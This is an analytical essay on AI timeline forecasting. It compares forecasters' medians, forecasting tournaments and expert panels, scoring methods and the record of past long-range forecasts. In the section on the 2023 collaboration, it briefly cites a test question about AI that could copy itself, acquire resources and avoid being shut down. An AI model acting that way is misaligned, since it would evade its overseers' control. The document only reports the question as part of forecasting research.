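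Kokotajlo's August median of November 2028 was close to the 2028 he had given when *AI 2027* came out. In the 16 months between, it had moved more than two years later and then back. If he had kept the same yearly odds, his median would have moved 16 months later simply because time had passed, so overall he had come to expect faster progress. A forecaster who reasons well can still move a median back and forth, provided their uncertainty falls on average. In an exchange with a reader, the AI Futures Project accepted this test but warned that evidence for a later date could make the forecast less certain by spreading the probability over more years.

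### Precise dates for imprecise beliefs

Some readers think nobody can predict dates like these so precisely. When one asked why Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25 to 23 per cent, another dismissed the change: "It was two coin tosses, it is still two coin tosses." The second reader also doubted that anyone could give a meaningful probability to an event with no precedent. Others complained that the milestone was vague, because the date of AGI depends on what "virtually all" cognitive tasks means.

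Forecasters' own remarks support part of this complaint. A commenter on the April update from AI Futures Project placed their own medians between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then withdrew the statement after more thought, admitting that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". Redwood Research roughly doubled its probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30 per cent, in a post whose author described such guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable".

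In the August charts, the reader who listed Kokotajlo's medians noticed that the one for fully automated AI research, December 2028, was a month later than the one for AGI. That order looks wrong, because AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks should be able to do AI research. It is a sign of false precision, and differences of a month or two in these forecasts probably mean nothing.

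AI Futures Project answered the general objection by arguing that numbers make reasoning easier to inspect. It acknowledged that many of its inputs were intuitive guesses, but said that weighing so many considerations is hard without a model. For example, Lifland's breakdown traced most of the difference between his forecast and Kokotajlo's to one input, which they couldn't have done if they had only said "fairly soon" and "somewhat later". It makes sense to keep the exact figures for calculations like this and to round them when telling the public what the authors believe.

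### Stating and planning around a range

Ord objects that no single year can represent a distribution as broad as Kokotajlo's, and this also applies to a median rounded to the nearest year. In his essay for Forethought, he warned that most people treat a named year as a deadline and may dismiss everyone associated with it if it passes uneventfully. He expected this to happen in 2027, because so many people had heard of the scenario and the press had often reported it as a sharp prediction.

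The two main authors' own disagreement is a reason to take his argument from disagreement seriously. They work together and share a model, yet their AGI medians were three years apart in April 2025 and about four years apart a year later. A reader pointed out that the gap had been growing relative to the time remaining. Lifland didn't think the ratio was the right measure, but he agreed in their exchange under his team's August update that the lack of convergence was "somewhat concerning". Another team member said it was causing them growing angst. If two people who share so much information can't agree, neither has much reason to be sure of a narrow range.

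Ord bases his planning advice on the same uncertainty. He supports some extra effort to prepare for early dates, because the world is least prepared for them, and wants governments to do more of this. But he thinks people already working on AI risk may be betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against one. If transformative AI (TAI) comes in 2035, different companies and politicians may be in charge, and public opinion may have changed. Plans tailored to present conditions would then be less useful, and slow projects such as training students or founding a research field would be more useful. Giving What We Can, a charity Ord co-founded in 2009, took 17 years to reach more than 10,000 members.

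Lifland's comments still suggest a reason to concentrate on early dates. He thinks an extra year matters more for decisions when AI is six months away than when it is a decade away. Someone with a year left has to drop most long projects, but someone with eleven years instead of ten can keep most of their plans.

Whether a slow project is worthwhile depends on the chance that TAI arrives before the project has an effect. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have one, and he gives TAI about a one in five chance of arriving sooner. Kokotajlo's August median was little more than two years away, so on his forecast the same book would probably be too late, even though his distribution also has a long tail.

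## Forecasting tournaments and panels: what argument and repeated questioning change

Kokotajlo and Lifland have worked together, but their forecasts still differ. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether argument changes forecasts more when participants come from opposing camps and have a reason to persuade each other. It ran a large tournament in 2022 and a small collaboration in 2023, and has surveyed a panel every month since 2025. The tournament and the panel both produced AI timelines. The collaboration was about the risk of catastrophe, so it shows how people respond to each other's arguments but provides little evidence about timelines.

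### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though an earlier account reverses the numbers. The superforecasters had earned their records in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved fairly soon. The experts included AI specialists and people who study other threats, such as nuclear war.

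Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. The organisers next combined these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and finally showed each team another team's arguments. The process took four months. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts, and also written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored until then, so participants also predicted each other's answers, which the institute could score at once.

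*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar and the institute, gives the final answers to two questions about AGI. The first was how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The second was when a single "advanced AI" system would pass four tests, including the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges.

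| Median answer | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Advanced AI, median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% interval | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

Only five AI specialists forecast Bostrom's verdict and nine forecast the date of advanced AI, so one or two different answers could have changed the medians in the last column. But the gap between superforecasters and experts is large on both questions. After four months, experts were still more than twice as confident as superforecasters that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050.

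These final figures don't show how far apart the groups were at the start. The institute's clearest evidence on persuasion comes from the forecasts of extinction risk. At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI specialist put it at 3 per cent. The institute concluded that neither group had materially changed the other's views.

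One team wrote in its summary that the disagreement about dates was mainly between people who extended the trend of the last year or two and people who looked at the whole history of AI. The first group saw impressive language models and milestones reached early, while the second saw about 75 years of optimistic predictions that hadn't come true. Both descriptions were accurate, so the groups could agree on the facts and still disagree about which period to use as a guide.

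The participants also read many of the forecasts described in earlier sections. Their teams cited Cotra's shorter timeline, Karnofsky's three probabilities, the AI Impacts survey and the Metaculus medians, and one team recommended deferring to such forecasts somewhat. The tournament's forecast dates are therefore not a fully independent check on those sources.

### The same people, asked again

Between November 2022 and February 2023 the institute sent participants a follow-up survey, with no discussion and no reward for accuracy. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave this a 13 per cent chance by 2070. In the tournament, the median had been higher, at 20.5 per cent, for Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists, even though that deadline is 20 years earlier.

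ChatGPT came out while the survey was running, but any effect would probably have been to raise the figure. More likely explanations are a stricter definition and the larger number of superforecasters who answered the follow-up question (78, compared with about 30).

Definitions can't explain another result in Hadshar's figures. The survey defined transformative AI as any scenario in which the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent in a year, and it separately asked whether growth would exceed 15 per cent by 2100.

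| Median answer in the follow-up survey | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2070, defined as growth above 15% | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

The second row should be at least as high as the first, because it covers 30 more years. Instead it is lower in every column, and among AI specialists it is only a third as high. The medians would have been consistent if every participant had answered consistently, so some must have given a lower probability for the later date, even though they had just spent months on forecasting. This may be because the words "transformative AI" made them think of AI's progress, while the other question made them think of economic history.

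### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's questions have since been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute published its scoring in September 2025 as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both superforecasters and AI specialists underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

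The largest surprise was in mathematics. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and AI specialists 8.6 per cent. A common way to score such a forecast is to square its distance from what happened, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters score

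(1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95,

and the specialists 0.84. Anyone who had said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

The specialists did better than the superforecasters, but still not well. The result suggests that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve in the first three years, and the superforecasters evidently did so despite their record on geopolitical questions. It doesn't show that the specialists' median of 2046 for advanced AI is better than the superforecasters' 2060.

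### Eight weeks between the worried and the unworried

The tournament's participants may not have engaged with each other, so in 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and had them work on the disagreement for eight weeks. The 11 worried participants were all specialists, and most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read each other's arguments and looked for questions answerable by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds.

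The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not when AGI would arrive. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. At the end, the worried group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The institute found moderate evidence that people had tried to understand the other side and had succeeded. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the gap. One of the best test questions the participants found was whether independent evaluators would find, by 2030, AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point.

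Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. They disagreed more about how quickly the world would change afterwards and about how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. When the institute asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. A person's timeline is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they think AI is, and debating the danger may not change their timeline.

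### A panel with monthly questions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. Its members answer a new set of questions each month and explain their answers in writing, but don't debate in teams. The institute repeats some questions later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

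Differences between professions explain little of the disagreement. When the institute compared the expert groups in pairs on each question, 7.8 per cent of the comparisons were statistically significant, and about 5 per cent would be significant by chance alone. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. A combined curve for this panel would therefore be much wider than a typical member's curve.

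### A share of votes reported as a probability

The most disputed early result came from a question about three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. In the "slow" scenario, it is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert estimate was 23 per cent for rapid and 28 per cent for slow, and the institute reported these figures as the scenarios' probabilities.

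In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a survey asks what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so a sensible answer is close to 0 or 100 per cent, even for someone who thinks an eruption is as likely as not.

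The blogger titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Imagine a panellist who gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. She thinks 90 per cent of the panel would recognise it if it came, and 20 per cent would choose "rapid" mistakenly if it didn't. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

This is also her best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which uses squared error. If the institute scored by absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20 per cent, the share in the likelier case. The same belief can therefore produce answers of 23, 36 or 20 per cent, depending on how she reads the question and how the institute scores it. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23 per cent implies that the panellist gives rapid progress only about a 4 per cent chance.

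Nobody knows how many panellists made such a calculation. One superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and titotal suspected that many others had too, because the scenarios were more than three pages long. If so, the published average mixes answers to different questions, and the probabilities can't be calculated from it.

The institute asked panellists to predict how experts in 2030 would vote because those votes can be counted even though the experts may disagree about which scenario came true, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts. The question also separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what they expect others to conclude. A commenter added that surveys often use such questions to get more honest answers. These are good reasons for including the question but not for presenting its answers as probabilities, and titotal suggested asking for the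 probability directly and adding a second question that can be scored.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its paper and summary. Both now state that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the paper's authors maintained that the mistake did not greatly affect its main findings, which rest on many other questions. Titotal agreed that the mistake didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

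Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had to choose this scenario, and seeing it labelled "slow" might have made faster progress seem normal. One of the paper's authors replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This reply answers the complaint about missing options, but only a second version of the question could show whether the labels influenced people. The author said the institute was testing how wording affects the panel.

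An earlier survey by the institute shows how large such effects can be, though it also asked about risk, not timelines. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent among people who answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. The author thought this problem was specific to measuring very low probabilities. That seems partly right, but a person who really believed 5 per cent could easily have written "1 in 20".

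### AGI by majority vote

In April and May 2026 the panel again forecast its own future opinion, now about AGI itself. This time the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. A majority will either agree or not, so the answer is a real probability and avoids titotal's objection. It still isn't quite the probability of AGI, because panellists might be slow to recognise AGI or say it exists before it does.

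The experts gave an 80 per cent chance and a conditional median year of 2050. The conditional median is earlier than their unconditional median because it excludes futures without agreement by 2100. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a conditional median year of 2047.

In the tournament, superforecasters put advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. They no longer expect AGI later than experts do, though the tournament's dates aren't comparable with the later ones because the people and definitions differ.

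The same wave included a question about AI's effect on society, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on average gave AI a 24 per cent chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11 per cent chance of reaching level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35 per cent chance of something close to TAI, whereas the same experts' medians imply only about a 20 per cent chance of an agreed AGI by 2039. Part of the difference comes from comparing an average with a median, but many experts may also think that AI can transform the world without meeting the institute's strict definition of AGI. Snodin's first calculation instead assumed that TAI would need AGI and that AGI often wouldn't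 be enough.

### What moved in nine months

The first wave had already included the question about AI's effect on society, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel has answered the AGI question only once, so no such comparison is possible yet.

Individual changes were often larger than these small averages. About a quarter of the participants moved by more than a whole level, 15 per cent up and 11 per cent down, so most of this movement cancelled out. Superforecasters started lower and moved further, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 levels to 0.17. In the tournament and the collaboration, months of organised argument had done little to bring forecasts closer together. Nine months of watching AI improve seem to have done more, although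 the question was different and the panel had no comparison group that had not seen the news.

Some of the panel's forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and the best models before it had solved one each. The forecast of 14 per cent therefore amounted to about two problems, and the model beat it by about three, which is a less dramatic miss than reaching the 2030 figure five years early suggests.

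The panel's forecasts about METR's measurements don't fit together well. When the survey opened in April 2026, AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 per cent reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate AI would reach eight hours in about September 2027, but the median expert's year for eight hours was 2030. The superforecasters' answer, 2028, implies much less of a slowdown. By May, while the survey was still open, METR had added a model that could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, nearly the experts' year-end figure.

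Todd compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results cover only short-range forecasts from one period of fast progress, so they can't establish who is right about 2050. But they weaken the case for preferring superforecasters' timelines just because superforecasters predict other things well.

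Superforecasters' advantage over machines is also shrinking. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with them on the institute's test of forecasting real events. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, had complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of an earlier wave left out important qualifications about when superforecasters expected AI to beat them.

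The panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered harm rather than timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The experts gave a separate figure for each scenario, so one can't tell from these figures how likely they think rapid progress is.

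## How past long-range forecasts turned out

Muehlhauser (2019) reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most questions in the project that produced the first superforecasters had deadlines one to six months away. AI timelines often run for decades. Nobody can check a forecast of transformative AI (TAI) until TAI arrives, and even then a single date won't show whether a forecaster judged well. If TAI comes in 2040, someone who gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2045 may have reasoned well or been lucky, and telling which takes many forecasts with known outcomes.

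### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average of squared errors like those given earlier for the tournament's mathematics forecasts. The squared error of one forecast is

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose someone makes two forecasts:

- 80 per cent, and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
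- 30 per cent, and the event doesn't happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

Their Brier score is 0.065, and lower is better.

A median year gives an event a 50 per cent chance of happening by then. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens by that year, so readers can't judge a single median year by its outcome. If a forecaster gives 50 per cent to each of a hundred separate events, about fifty should happen, and readers can check this by counting.

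The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes p but states q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero only when forecasters state what they believe. The second is the measure of uncertainty that Augenblick and Rabin used, and it remains even when the forecaster is honest. It is small when the outcome is nearly certain and large when it could go either way, so people can get good scores by choosing easy questions. Brier scores therefore compare people fairly only when they answer the same questions.

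Another problem with AI timelines is that even a hundred forecasts of when AGI will arrive can be checked against only one outcome, so an unlikely turn of events would make nearly all of them look bad at once.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

The oldest known poll on the subject dates from 1972. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach human-level intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, named after the researcher who published the results, describes the answers as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. The method is barely documented, so we don't know how long the respondents thought about their answers.

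In Michie's 1972 poll, the respondents who chose 20 years were wrong by 1992. But *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) points out that almost three quarters of the predictions had still not failed more than 40 years after the poll. The 50-year answers pointed to 2022, and they now look too early as well, at least by the demanding definitions in the AI Impacts surveys. Even so, the respondents were much more cautious than early AI researchers are popularly remembered as being. They gave dates without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

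A larger collection mostly covers predictions that people chose to make in public. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Some were based on models or trends, and others only on the predictor's feelings. Armstrong reduced each timeline to one date. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which the predictor gave AI a 50 per cent chance, or the median expert's answer in a survey. He did not adjust dates that were for partial or superintelligent AI.

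About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen had failed by 2012 because AI had not arrived by the predicted date, and these were for similar numbers of years ahead. But this group could not include predictions for dates after 2012, so it left out the more distant ones. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected this idea because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

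The best-known result of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that the database had no column for expertise. The researchers had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's appeal to experts. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

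Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 per cent for AGI researchers, 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. The groups seem to differ, although the data are sparse. People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that optimism of this kind makes such a group's median about two decades earlier, and that publishing mainly short-range predictions moves the median by less than a decade.

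Someone who says "20 years away" decade after decade isn't necessarily reasoning badly, since constant yearly odds keep the median equally distant. Suppose AI really had an even chance of arriving within 20 years in 1960, and the odds never changed. The chance of reaching 2010 without it would be

0.5^(50/20) ≈ 18%.

That would be bad luck but not very surprising. The repeated failures are a reason to distrust confident early dates, but they are weaker evidence against forecasters who gave a 50 per cent chance.

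### Thirty-two milestones from the 2016 survey

The 2016 AI Impacts survey is more useful for scoring because it covered many small achievements as well as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts for 32 of these achievements, using the median answers of researchers who had said when each task would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The researchers' estimates were quick and unaided.

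Levermore had to make several assumptions. The survey called a task feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of trying. Outsiders can't see that, so he counted a task only if somebody had publicly done it by February 2023. That was six and a half years after the survey, and he compared the results with the forecasts for five and a half years. Few researchers had given a probability for exactly that time. If they gave a task a 10 per cent chance within 3 years and a 50 per cent chance within 10 years, he used 10 per cent. A straight line between the two points would give 24 per cent.

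By his count, AI had managed 10 of the 32 tasks, and the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been about 0.26 if they had put every task 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every task 1.5 times closer. So the researchers were about right on the overall pace, with no clear lean towards early or late dates. They expected slower progress than there was on writing text and code, and faster progress than there was on games and robots.

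Levermore's rounding seems to have made little difference, though he thought it penalised the researchers unfairly. Joining the points in his table with straight lines instead gives a score of 0.22 and an expected total of just over 9 tasks. His verdicts on individual tasks matter more, since changing one from "not done" to "done" for a task with a 10 per cent forecast adds 0.025 to the score.

Yet 0.21 is only slightly better than the score from giving every task the same chance. Someone who knew only the researchers' expected total, and so gave all 32 tasks a 28 per cent chance, would have scored 0.22. The researchers did have some idea of which tasks would come sooner. With the straight-line method, they gave an average probability of 37 per cent to the tasks AI had managed and 25 per cent to the rest. But they were badly wrong about some tasks they expected early, such as beating people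 at the video game *Angry Birds*, and these errors cancelled nearly all of that advantage.

The check also came just before several years of fast progress. The researchers had given AI an even chance of winning the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, by 2051, which was then 35 years away. AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 make that date look too late. A new count might show that the researchers' forecasts were too late overall.

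Such a count could also help to show which form of question produces more accurate forecasts. Levermore scored only the answers to fixed-probability questions, because the shortest period in the fixed-year questions was ten years. That period ended in August 2026. Researchers asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a top-forty song said in 10 years, while those asked for the chance of it happening within 10 years said 27.5 per cent. Across the ten tasks Levermore compared, the fixed-year form gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. Scoring both forms against the same outcomes would show whether the more cautious answers were more accurate.

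### World politics 25 years ahead

Very few studies have scored forecasts over decades. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters judged whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and whether national borders would change.

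Specialists did better than well-informed generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting border changes. Accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where the specialists had no advantage. The follow-up article *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* calls it surprising that nuclear experts could still tell which countries were likely to acquire nuclear weapons 25 years ahead. Tetlock had earlier written that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics even ten years ahead, except for obvious things and lucky hits.

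These forecasts were close to gut estimates because the forecasters had little time to deliberate. Tetlock and colleagues also list small samples and a flawed probability scale among the study's weaknesses. They had chosen subjects that gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Borders and nuclear status change slowly, for known reasons, and have a long history from which to estimate how often changes happen, but TAI has no such history. Telling a higher-risk country such as Pakistan from a lower-risk one such as Ireland is also a different skill from judging when something will happen, which a timeline requires.

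The specialists' advantage depended on which events happened to occur. It would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Even over 25 years, the outcome of one close call or one unexpected event can change who looks like the better forecaster.

Tetlock and colleagues also write that people tend to settle on how likely an event feels and then barely adjust for the length of time. If the yearly chance stays constant, someone who gives an event a 50 per cent chance within five years should give it about 97 per cent within 25. Instead they might say 50, 60 and 60 per cent for 5, 10 and 25 years. If the initial 50 per cent was too high, adjusting too little for time can partly offset that error, and the 25-year forecast may score well because of the two mistakes. A good long-range score is therefore weak evidence that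 the forecaster's probabilities made sense across all the periods.

### Experts against simple models

Energy technology allows a cleaner comparison between judgement and calculation, because costs such as that of a solar panel are easy to measure. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past cost forecasts for six energy technologies, made in various years, with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from structured interviews or surveys in which experts gave a range of possible costs, and the others came from four simple models.

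The models used one of two rules. Under Moore's law, in the general form that applies to costs, the cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a steady percentage each time the total amount ever built doubles:

cost = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b),

where C₀ is the starting cost, Q₀ and Q are the amounts built by the start and by the later date, and b sets the speed. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, three doublings cut it to 0.8³, or about 51 per cent of what it was. Neither rule contains any engineering.

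The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. But both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, despite their weaker record.

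Experts surveyed in 2015 made the same error about wind power, expecting costs to fall far more slowly than they did. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts surveyed in 2020 forecast costs about 50 per cent lower than those forecast in 2015. Much of that revision came from five years of evidence. The wind experts underestimated the pace of progress, whereas the people who made the failed AI predictions overestimated it, so the record doesn't support a general rule that technology takes longer than experts think.

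*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most models of the energy system and the economy have overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how quickly people would install them. The paper instead uses simple statistical methods that researchers have tested against past data for more than 50 technologies.

Experts' forecast ranges are often too narrow. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with the true value falling outside the stated range too often. If a forecaster gives 80 per cent intervals for many quantities and only half contain the true value, the intervals are too narrow even if the medians are right on average.

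Armstrong and Sotala give reasons to expect AI experts to forecast poorly without a model. People learn to judge well when a task repeats, they soon find out whether they were right, and they can break the problem into parts. Someone forecasting human-level AI has never seen it arrive and may wait decades to learn whether they were right. In many fields, experts who write down their criteria and let a formula apply them get better results than experts who judge each case directly. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) review several famous cases and also favour models over expert judgement.

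A model of TAI won't necessarily beat a gut estimate. Meng and colleagues' models forecast costs by extending a series of measured costs. A model of TAI has to use something measurable, such as computing power or task length, to forecast an event that nobody has seen. Someone must guess what level that event requires, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses about task length differed by a factor of 125.

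Armstrong and Sotala make a related distinction between "grind" and "insight". Project managers can predict grind, meaning steady work with known methods, reasonably well, but they can't predict insight, such as when a mathematician will solve a famous problem. Forecasters who predict that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain power assume that only grind remains, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many never argued for this. There is good reason to think simple models are better at forecasting the inputs to AI progress, such as the price of computation, but much less reason to think they are better at forecasting the date of TAI itself.

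### Why the record is thin

Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts of ten years or more because Open Philanthropy needed to know how much to rely on its own. He found a few systematic reviews, including Fye et al. (2013) and Kott and Perconti (2018), and then commissioned a follow-up from the 2013 team. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One, from 1964, was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer might qualify, or a program that can only pass IQ tests. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. In 1980 somebody predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the reviewers had to guess whether this was right because neither of their two sources gave a figure for that year.

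Forecasts from AI surveys can also be hard to check after their dates have passed. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly perform. The median answer was 21.5 per cent at the time and 40 per cent within five years. Those five years ended in 2023, but there is no agreed count of all paid tasks to compare with the forecast.

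It is hard to learn much from even a clear, checkable forecast without knowing how confident the forecaster was. A forecaster who gets half of their predictions right is well calibrated if they gave each a 50 per cent chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90 per cent. Muehlhauser found that most forecasters gave no probabilities, or used words like "likely", which people interpret very differently. He also rarely found a baseline to compare the forecasts with, such as a simple extension of the trend or a poll of educated people at the time. Without a baseline, a high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy.

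Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since the organisers of most exercises never planned to check the answers. Few exercises assigned methods at random, so a group's greater accuracy might have come from a better method, better forecasters or easier questions.

Tetlock's work avoids many of these faults, so Muehlhauser relied on it most. People often cite Tetlock's earlier research to argue that expert forecasts are little better than chance after five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy fell towards chance over that period, but less than the claim had led him to expect. The situation for AI has improved only slightly, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still listed a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses in 2026.

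### One-year forecasts of AI

Short-range forecasts of AI are now much easier to find. In the contest where Cotra came third, which closed in early 2025, the 421 participants forecast where AI would be by the end of that year. They answered individually online, with recent figures in front of them, and many of those who explained their answers had extended past trends. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

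| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
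| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

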